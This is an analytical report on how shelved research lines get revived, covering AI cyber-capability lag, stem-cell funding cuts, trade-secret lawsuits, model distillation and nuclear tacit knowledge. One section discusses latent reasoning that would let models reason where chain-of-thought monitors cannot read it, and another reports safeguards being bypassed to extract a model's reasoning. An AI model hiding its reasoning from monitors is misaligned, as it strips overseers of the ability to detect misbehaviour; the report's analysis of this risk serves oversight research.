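In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower skill, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated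 company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

A model that is only months behind can still be much less capable. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out after both but matched a model from before the jumps. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps, or show how far behind they are in other skills. In October, Epoch AI used its own hacking index and put Z.ai's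 newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

These figures tell a sponsor how soon others may reach an ability that the whole industry is chasing. They can't tell it what will happen to a research line that nobody else wants. The time until a successor appears has two parts:

T = S + B

S is the wait until someone starts, and B is the time they need to build. For leading language models, S is zero or negative because rivals started before the original was finished, so the measured lag is nearly all B. For an unpopular line of research, S can make up most of the lag, whether B is four months or two years. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone takes the line up, the average wait is about 20 years, and there is a 60% chance that nobody will have started within ten years.

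The average lag also leaves out methods that no open-weight developer ever tried to copy, even though their lag is infinite.

### Two lines their owners gave up

Face search lets someone photograph a stranger and find other pictures of that person online, often with a name attached. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built such a tool and decided not to release it because people might misuse it. Facebook's engineers later built a similar tool for internal use, which the company also did not release.

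Other companies eventually built face search tools. In 2016 the Russian company NtechLab launched FindFace, which matched photographs to profiles on Russia's largest social network. Clearview AI, an American start-up founded in 2017, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces the ability to search them. The New York Times revealed Clearview's work in January 2020, when the company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its service.

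Clearview could work from published research without Google's code. Neural networks had made face recognition far more accurate since 2011, and researchers had published how. Google had given up the product but kept improving the underlying method and publishing its work. In 2015, its researchers described FaceNet, a network that turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. A search then only has to find the closest lists.

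It is hard to know how much of the five or six years' delay was due to Google's restraint. A small company could hardly have matched the tool in 2011, before the better methods existed. By 2017, Clearview mainly added a willingness to copy photographs without permission and sell the results. Several European regulators fined it. In 2022 it settled an American lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies, but it kept selling to the police. The larger companies' decision delayed face search but did not prevent it, and the first sellers were companies with less to lose from a scandal.

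Neural network research took much longer to resume. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, with US Navy funding, built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images by adjusting its weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do. The best-known example is that a single unit cannot be made to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must switch on for either input alone, so both weights, w₁ and w₂, must be greater than t. It must stay off when neither input is on, so t cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on.

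Networks with more layers escape this limit, but in 1969 no practical way to train them was widely known. Funding was already moving to other kinds of AI, and by the mid-1970s little was left for neural networks. A few researchers in Japan, Finland and the United States continued on modest budgets, often in psychology or physics departments. Paul Werbos described a suitable training method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but few people read it. The field revived only in the 1980s, particularly after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method, now known as backpropagation, in 1986. Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. They became the dominant approach in AI after 2012, when cheaper computing and much larger datasets made big networks practical.

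Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 paper, although Rosenblatt's work was public throughout and nobody had banned the research. Copying the perceptron would have reproduced its limits, so the researchers who carried on had to invent what was missing, which was not really replication. They also had to persist for years with little reason to expect success. Like other famous survivals, this one is a poor guide to how long a typical neglected idea goes without revival.

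### American stem-cell research after 2001

Stem-cell research offers better evidence than a few well-known cases because economists have studied how a funding cut affected the whole field. Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. American researchers first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells), but not for creating or studying new ones. Private and state funding for that work remained legal.

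In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect through citations. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers cited them each year, separating American from foreign authors. As a control they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American laboratories had also pioneered that field, and it had also taken off in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it. Other stem-cell research was closer in subject, but the policy probably affected it too, because scientists could switch to it when money for embryonic cells ran short.

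The comparison works roughly like this:

effect = (US change ÷ foreign change, stem cells) ÷ (US change ÷ foreign change, control)

As an invented example, suppose the yearly count of citing papers on stem cells rose 1.5-fold in the United States and 3-fold abroad, while the control counts rose 2-fold in the United States and 2.5-fold abroad. The effect is (1.5 ÷ 3) ÷ (2 ÷ 2.5), or 0.625. American stem-cell research would be 37.5% below the expected level even though it had grown. The study's models also adjust for the calendar year, each paper's age and how often people tend to cite that paper.

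Furman and colleagues found that American output fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap narrowed from 2004 to 2007. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues than for purely American ones.

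The leading universities could raise their own money. Harvard, for example, sought donations for the research soon after the announcement, and private funding nationwide seems to have roughly matched federal funding. Scientists who used both had to do the restricted work in a physically and organisationally separate laboratory, which was a serious burden for a small institution. States were slower to fund the research, and New Jersey paid the first state research grants in December 2005, more than four years after the policy began.

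The estimate of 35 to 40% exaggerates how much research the world lost, because it counts twice any work that moved abroad. If a British laboratory produced a paper that would otherwise have come from an American one, the American count fell and the foreign count rose. The estimate is still a fair measure of how far the United States fell behind. It also leaves out anyone who started a new approach that no longer built on the 16 papers.

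Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a milder conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found a brief early lag but no significant overall effect on the amount of American research. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) likewise found that the American contribution had stayed high, in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*. The findings on timing are largely consistent across the studies, and the recovery carries more weight when the period studied is longer.

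Vakili and colleagues also compared each group of countries' share of this research with its share of two unrestricted fields:

| Country group | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal funding limits) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

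The American share held up, but the share from restrictive countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, was less than half their share in either of the other fields. Most of these countries had banned some of the research, while the United States had only limited who would pay for it. The difference is consistent with legal bans reducing research more than budget cuts do, but it is only a correlation. Public attitudes that lead a country to restrict research may also discourage scientists from doing it.

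Within the United States, research became concentrated in states that funded it, especially California and Massachusetts. Nearly 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. American researchers worked with colleagues in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with those in countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told the political scientist Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given them an opportunity, so the announcement itself may have led others to take up the research.

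The policy had its largest effect on the work it targeted, deriving new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of this work declined, while researchers in countries with flexible policies increased theirs. Such work made up less than a tenth of the field's publications, so the decline barely shows in the totals.

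Stem cells were an exciting field with rich donors, and many scientists thought the restrictions were wrong. Furman and colleagues chose the case partly because researchers were likely to find ways around the policy. The case shows that a popular line of research can lose its largest sponsor and recover after two or three bad years, but not that a line scientists have lost interest in would do the same.

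### Reasoning that nobody can read

A dispute over reasoning models may lead to a line of research being abandoned, and outsiders could track what follows from the start. Today's reasoning models mostly write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language. Developers can search this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of intent to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to take care not to lose it. The signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

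One way to lose the ability to read a model's reasoning is latent reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps without writing them down. After each step, a normal language model converts its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, into one token, which it then reads back in. In a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, the model skips the conversion and feeds the numbers straight back into itself. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A model is unlikely to use all of that space, but it could in principle keep several lines of thought open at once, and people couldn't simply read them.

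Research on the method continued after the appeal. Jonas Geiping and colleagues had already released a model in February 2025 with 3.5 billion weights that repeats some of its internal processing many times before it produces each word. In October 2025, three months after the appeal, researchers led by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released the weights of two smaller models built on a related idea. The organisers of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a workshop on latent and implicit thinking for 2026.

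Latent reasoning is not yet a case of abandoned research continuing elsewhere, because no laboratory has publicly committed to giving it up. Korbak and colleagues asked only for caution. If the leading companies made that commitment now, a successor could start from existing papers, code and small working models, but would lack proof that the method is worthwhile at the scale of a leading model. If a rival supplied that proof, the others would face pressure to follow, as in the race after o1. Without it, latent reasoning could remain a minor academic subject for years, as neural networks did.

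Even one successor could do serious harm. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes using readable reasoning as part of the argument that a model is safe to deploy, which works only if the most advanced models continue to reason in text that monitors can follow. If they don't, the paper proposes training a second model to translate the unreadable reasoning into words, but checking the translation would be a further problem.

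*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an easy way to track whether models' written reasoning remains useful for monitoring. A language model grades another model's written reasoning on legibility, whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. A fall in coverage from one model to the next could mean that the newer model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Outsiders can apply the test to open-weight models, but many companies show users only a summary of their models' reasoning, which can read well even if the original reasoning is illegible or incomplete.

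## Staff moves, theft and distillation

A company's research can reach others even if the company publishes nothing about it. Its researchers may leave for a competitor, someone may steal its files, or a rival may train a new model on the outputs of one the company sells. Each route transfers different parts of the work, and the law treats each differently.

### What a departing researcher may take

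Researchers who change jobs may lawfully take their general skills, anything in the published literature and much of the tacit knowledge they picked up from colleagues. They also remember what their old team tried without success. Teams rarely publish these failures, and knowing about them can save a later team months of work, although the old employer may claim some of this knowledge as confidential. Researchers must leave behind weights, code, data and internal documents. American courts generally protect a confidential method even when an employee has only memorised it, but an employer can't check what someone remembers the way it can search a laptop for files.

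One of employers' two main legal tools is the non-compete clause, a promise in an employment contract not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. It blocks the move whether or not the employee knows any secrets. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, does not enforce such clauses. Most other American states enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable, and Chinese law allows them for up to two years.

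Trade-secret law lets people change employers but restricts what they can do with secret information. An owner suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently does not violate the Act.

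In some states, a court can restrict a former employee only because the new job is so similar to the old one that the old employer's secrets are bound to come out. Lawyers call this inevitable disclosure. California's courts reject it, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. They don't treat having a secret, or being likely to use it later, as misappropriation. Federal law allows orders against threatened misappropriation, but a judge must base any limits on a new job on evidence of a threat, not merely on what the person knows.

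These rules fit abandoned research badly. In a civil case only the secret's owner can sue, and an owner that has lost interest in the work may not bother. A company that stopped for safety reasons could try to use trade-secret law to keep former staff from restarting the work elsewhere, but it would have to discover that they had restarted it and persuade a judge that the secret still had actual or potential economic value.

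### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's xAI says eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. It sued Li in August and OpenAI in September, accusing OpenAI of encouraging the thefts. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

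Judge Rita Lin soon issued a temporary order barring Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets, as CCN's *Elon Musk* reported. In the order, Lin also found that xAI was likely to win against Li, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Judges make such findings early and on limited evidence, so this was not a verdict. In June 2026 the lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were still open, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

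Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026, let xAI revise its complaint, and dismissed the revised version for good on 15 June. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Otherwise, she reasoned, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's experience. xAI had also failed to show that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

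At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Lin therefore decided that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not amount to a case against OpenAI. She did not decide whether Li took anything. The restraining order xAI won against Li had also weakened its later claim, because OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order. He never started work there, so xAI had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used whatever he took.

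If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that stolen material shaped OpenAI's models. The use of a stolen training method is harder to detect than the use of a stolen customer list, because even a model's developers cannot fully explain where its abilities come from.

Courts have sometimes accepted indirect evidence instead. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a preliminary injunction against AllRide, a competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The argument from speed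 would be weaker against a leading AI company, since such companies often make sudden gains.

In a similar dispute over consumer devices, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple engineers in July 2026. Apple alleges that one of the engineers asked job candidates still at Apple to bring parts and design files to interviews, and that the other downloaded confidential files after leaving, according to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*. OpenAI and both men deny the claims. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that Apple learned OpenAI's device plans from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple denies using the employee to learn those plans, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

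OpenAI also said in its filing that 400 people had left Apple to join it, while Apple's suit names two. Even if every allegation in these cases is true, most knowledge that moves between technology companies probably moves lawfully, with employees who are never sued.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors have proved one major theft of AI technology in court. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputing systems while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls this the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

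The files described the machinery for training and running models, not the weights of any finished model. Anyone who received them would still have needed to build or buy the hardware and train a model on it. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. It does not require that the government gained anything, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone in China had built a system from the files.

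### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how AI companies could protect their model weights and methods. A 2024 report led by Sella Nevo ranked attackers in five classes and set out a matching level of security for each.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
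| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group; also a lone insider |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal group, but they are in the third class because they already have access. A company that can keep out a skilled hacker may still be unable to stop one of its own researchers.

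Weights have some natural protection because the file is large and few people need to read it. From the second security level upwards, RAND's plan keeps weights on servers and off employees' laptops. Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work in a lab does not require direct access to a leading model's full weights. A company can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabyte a second, a 200-gigabyte file takes about 2.3 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. A three-kilobyte note explaining a new training method takes three thousandths of a second, and an employee could remember the method without copying anything.

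In 2026 RAND extended its plan to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that a company cannot gather these insights in one place, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the shortest. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

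Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Experts rated several of them, including leaks through former employees, as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Only 20 experts took part. They judged what was possible and did not count actual thefts, so the ratings do not measure how often leaks happen.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the work they need. This hinders researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from several teams. At the highest security level, researchers could not work from home or travel freely, and some might have to live on site. The experts agreed that such measures would have serious drawbacks but disagreed about whether the protection justified them. A newer difficulty is that an AI coding assistant that can read the whole company's code may reveal one team's secrets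 to another.

A thief can run stolen model weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. Anyone with these resources can apply the method to every later model they build. For example, someone who stole the technique for training models on human ratings before its inventors published it would not have gained a finished model, but could have made all their own models more useful.

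Methods also lose value as other people discover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method that halves that amount is therefore worth about eight months of the field's average progress. A method from a neglected line of research could keep its value much longer because few people are looking for it.

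### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher. The person distilling the model writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. After throwing out the bad replies, they train the student to predict the good ones token by token. If the replies include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the steps as well as the answers, which is one reason companies hide that reasoning.

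AI Frontiers misleadingly describes distillation as a way to partly reconstruct a model's weights. The student model has its own weights and may have a completely different design. It does not get the teacher's code, training data or methods either, and it may do badly on questions unlike those it was trained on. Companies often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The controversy is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

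### What Anthropic claims about Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models in "industrial-scale campaigns". The House Select Committee on the CCP repeats Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If the average reply was 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the three companies together collected 16 billion tokens. That is less than a five-hundredth of the 10 trillion tokens in the training example at the start of this report. Training a student model with 100 billion weights on them once would take about 10²² FLOP, or about 40 minutes on the cluster that needed 17 days for the first stage. Distillation on this scale could improve a base model with little computing, but could not replace one. Anthropic says that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of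 computing to distil effectively.

Other American companies have made similar claims. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that DeepSeek's R1 used phrases and reasoning patterns like those of OpenAI's models. In February OpenAI said most of the hostile distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and said such attacks were not limited to China.

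All these accusers have an interest in the outcome. The companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites distillation as a reason for tighter chip export controls and new laws. The committee uses the claims to support bills it wants Congress to pass.

DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the accusation while *Nature* was reviewing its paper on R1, which the journal published in September 2025. The company's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained some AI-generated text. The denial came before Anthropic's claims and does not address them. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for China's laboratories, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. These statements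 suggest that the practice is common, but do not confirm Anthropic's figures or its claims about the three companies.

Outsiders can confirm that there is a large grey market in access to American models. The committee points to public request-relaying software that people have copied about 11,000 times, and to online shops that have sold access to Claude tens of thousands of times. But many of those customers probably just want to use Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Only Anthropic has the account records that could link the exchanges to particular companies, so an independent auditor would need to see those records to check the claim.

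The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the students improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's replies and comparing the results. A similar writing style is weak evidence, because a model can pick it up from AI-generated text on the web. It is reasonable to believe that some Chinese developers distil American models, but it is much less clear how much they depend on it.

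### Proposals to limit copying

The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to treat hostile distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, like the export of a restricted product. Its definition would cover anyone who gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor. As worded, the last condition would turn an ordinary breach of contract into a national security matter. The committee also wants officials to consider adding the three companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and to refer suitable cases to prosecutors.

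Anthropic asks for a law stating that such distillation is illegal, and rules that make it easier for American laboratories to share information about attacks with one another and the government. The White House's science office has published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets because other legal protection for AI is thin.

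Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should keep secret, because spreading a method that improves medical reasoning has very different effects from spreading one that helps people build weapons. None of these proposals would recover an idea that is already published or that a former employee has lawfully taken to a new job.

### What this means for shelved systems

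OpenAI never gave the public access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders have no replies from which to distil it. To continue work on that model, they would need to get help from an insider, obtain stolen files or rediscover what OpenAI did.

There are two partial exceptions. Developers often let outside testers use a model before release, and the testers' saved replies could serve as training data, though there would usually be far fewer than in a large campaign. A shelved model may also have a close relative on the market. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, distilling the newer model would copy some of the abilities they share.

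A product that its owner withdraws after release is more exposed. The owner can stop new requests, but people can still train on the replies they saved, even years later.

A shelved model's weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. Theft is harder if the weights are encrypted and very few people have the key than if they are left on an old server that nobody monitors. Deleting every copy prevents this kind of theft, but the staff still know how they trained the model, and they have more reason than most to look for another job because their project has just ended.

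## The know-how and computing power a successor needs

When a sponsor ends a line of research, some of the staff take their skills to other employers. Others retire, change fields or forget. If nobody practises a skill for long enough, a successor may have every document and still be unable to repeat the work. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case, because spies passed on the documents early and few people have ever designed a bomb.

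### Whether the bomb can be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the University of Edinburgh researchers MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the atomic bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what most people assume. The physics will stay in the textbooks, but they argued that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which anyone can store and copy. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most riders could not say how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

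If weapons designers stop designing and die without training anyone, their tacit knowledge is lost. A country could still build a bomb later, but the weapon would have been uninvented in the limited sense that the country would have to relearn much of the work by trial and error, as the inventors did.

Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected the nuclear material to be hard to produce and the bomb itself to be easy. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

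MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then the laboratories had put as much of their knowledge as they could into computer programs, some up to a million lines long. The designers insisted that the programs only approximated reality and that people still had to judge the results. The designers had learned to judge them from older colleagues and from watching tests. At the time, no more than a few dozen Americans had the full experience.

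The rest of the evidence is the record of countries that built a bomb after the Americans. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the argument, gives approximate dates:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American design, from a spy |
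| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapon design |

The Soviet and British teams that set out to copy the American bomb each took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that a spy's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". The British hoped to skip most of what Los Alamos had done. In 1944 they planned an atomic research centre with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

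### Objections to the argument

The dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Every country on the list had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how much money they gave the work and how urgently they pursued it. Britain's programme, for example, had trouble getting other parts of the state to release skilled staff.

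Many of the designers also had a motive for saying that only testing could teach the job, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie answers that the minority who favoured a ban said the same about judgement. The laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their programs were enough, though they might have liked to.

Some historical evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. The first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, while Livermore's first two tests failed, even though it belonged to the country with the most experience. Livermore probably failed because it deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so tacit knowledge may matter less to a careful imitator than to an innovator. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb also made the step faster than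 the Americans had.

In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, which suggests that a small group can regenerate explicit knowledge. They did not have to build anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about the practical skills that the Soviet and British teams were slow to acquire.

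A successor can also buy machines that do what skilled workers once did by hand. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the best test of whether such purchases are enough, because international inspectors examined it closely after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had money, a thorough collection of published research, relevant computer programs and a lot of imported equipment, yet after about 15 years it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid set the programme back badly by disabling its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie also quotes an assessment that the programme's great weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel".

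MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave three reasons not to exaggerate uninvention. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, so a new team would not give up after early failures. Related industries, above all nuclear power, keep some of the skills alive. All the well-documented programmes aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so there may be a cruder, quicker route that nobody has tried. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lost skill as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials, institutions and political ideas that support the weapons.

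The claim that the need for tacit knowledge causes delay survives these objections. MacKenzie compares this need to friction, which slows a machine without stopping it. He expects that after a long enough gap, even a country with full records would need so much effort to rebuild its arsenal that others might notice in time. This is only a hope, since several states have kept banned arms programmes secret for years.

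### Fogbank

The United States unintentionally lost the ability to make Fogbank, the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government closed the plant that made it, and years later needed more to refurbish its ageing W76 warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American stockpile, realised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make any, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

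NNSA anticipated the problem and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the substitute was not ready until late in the process. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems.

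NNSA eventually succeeded in making Fogbank again. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, the agency says the job was harder because many of the experienced staff had retired after the plant closed. It solved the problems with help from other nuclear sites and private companies, and describes the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

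Fogbank has become a favourite example of forgotten technology, but lost skill only partly explains NNSA's delay and extra cost. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the GAO report as blaming poor planning and management at least as much. The report supports that reading, since it says NNSA might have avoided both problems by carrying out its own plan. However, NNSA needed the plan only because the skill had been lost.

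NNSA could also afford the loss. The $69 million is about 3% of the $2.1 billion it estimates it spent on refurbishing all its weapons between 2003 and 2008. It had a large budget and its own laboratories, and it knew what the material had to do. A foreign successor or a small company would have had a harder time working from the same paperwork.

### Fields that lose their leading scientist

Sudden deaths are a better test of how much one person matters to a field than retirements, which remove skills gradually and often happen because the field is already in decline. A sudden death removes a person's knowledge at once, whether or not the research was going well. The 2019 paper *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with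 similar fields whose leading figures were still alive.

After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more on average, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. These newcomers built on different earlier work. The economists suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader who was still alive.

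The subject therefore survived, and even grew, while the leader's approach to it faded. If a research line means one particular method, many of these lines shrank, and tracking only the number of papers on the subject would not show it.

A scientist's death is only loosely comparable to the abandonment of research. After a death, the subject is still legal, funding agencies still pay for it, and plenty of trained people are free to enter, whereas a sponsor who withdraws takes away at least the money. Most of the work in the study also needed a laboratory rather than an industrial plant, so a newcomer could start without an organisation like Los Alamos.

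### What copies exactly in AI and what does not

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can be sent as a file. Anyone who has the model's weights can copy it, run it and adapt it to new tasks with methods that thousands of people understand. Tacit knowledge hardly matters for a successor who wants to do only that.

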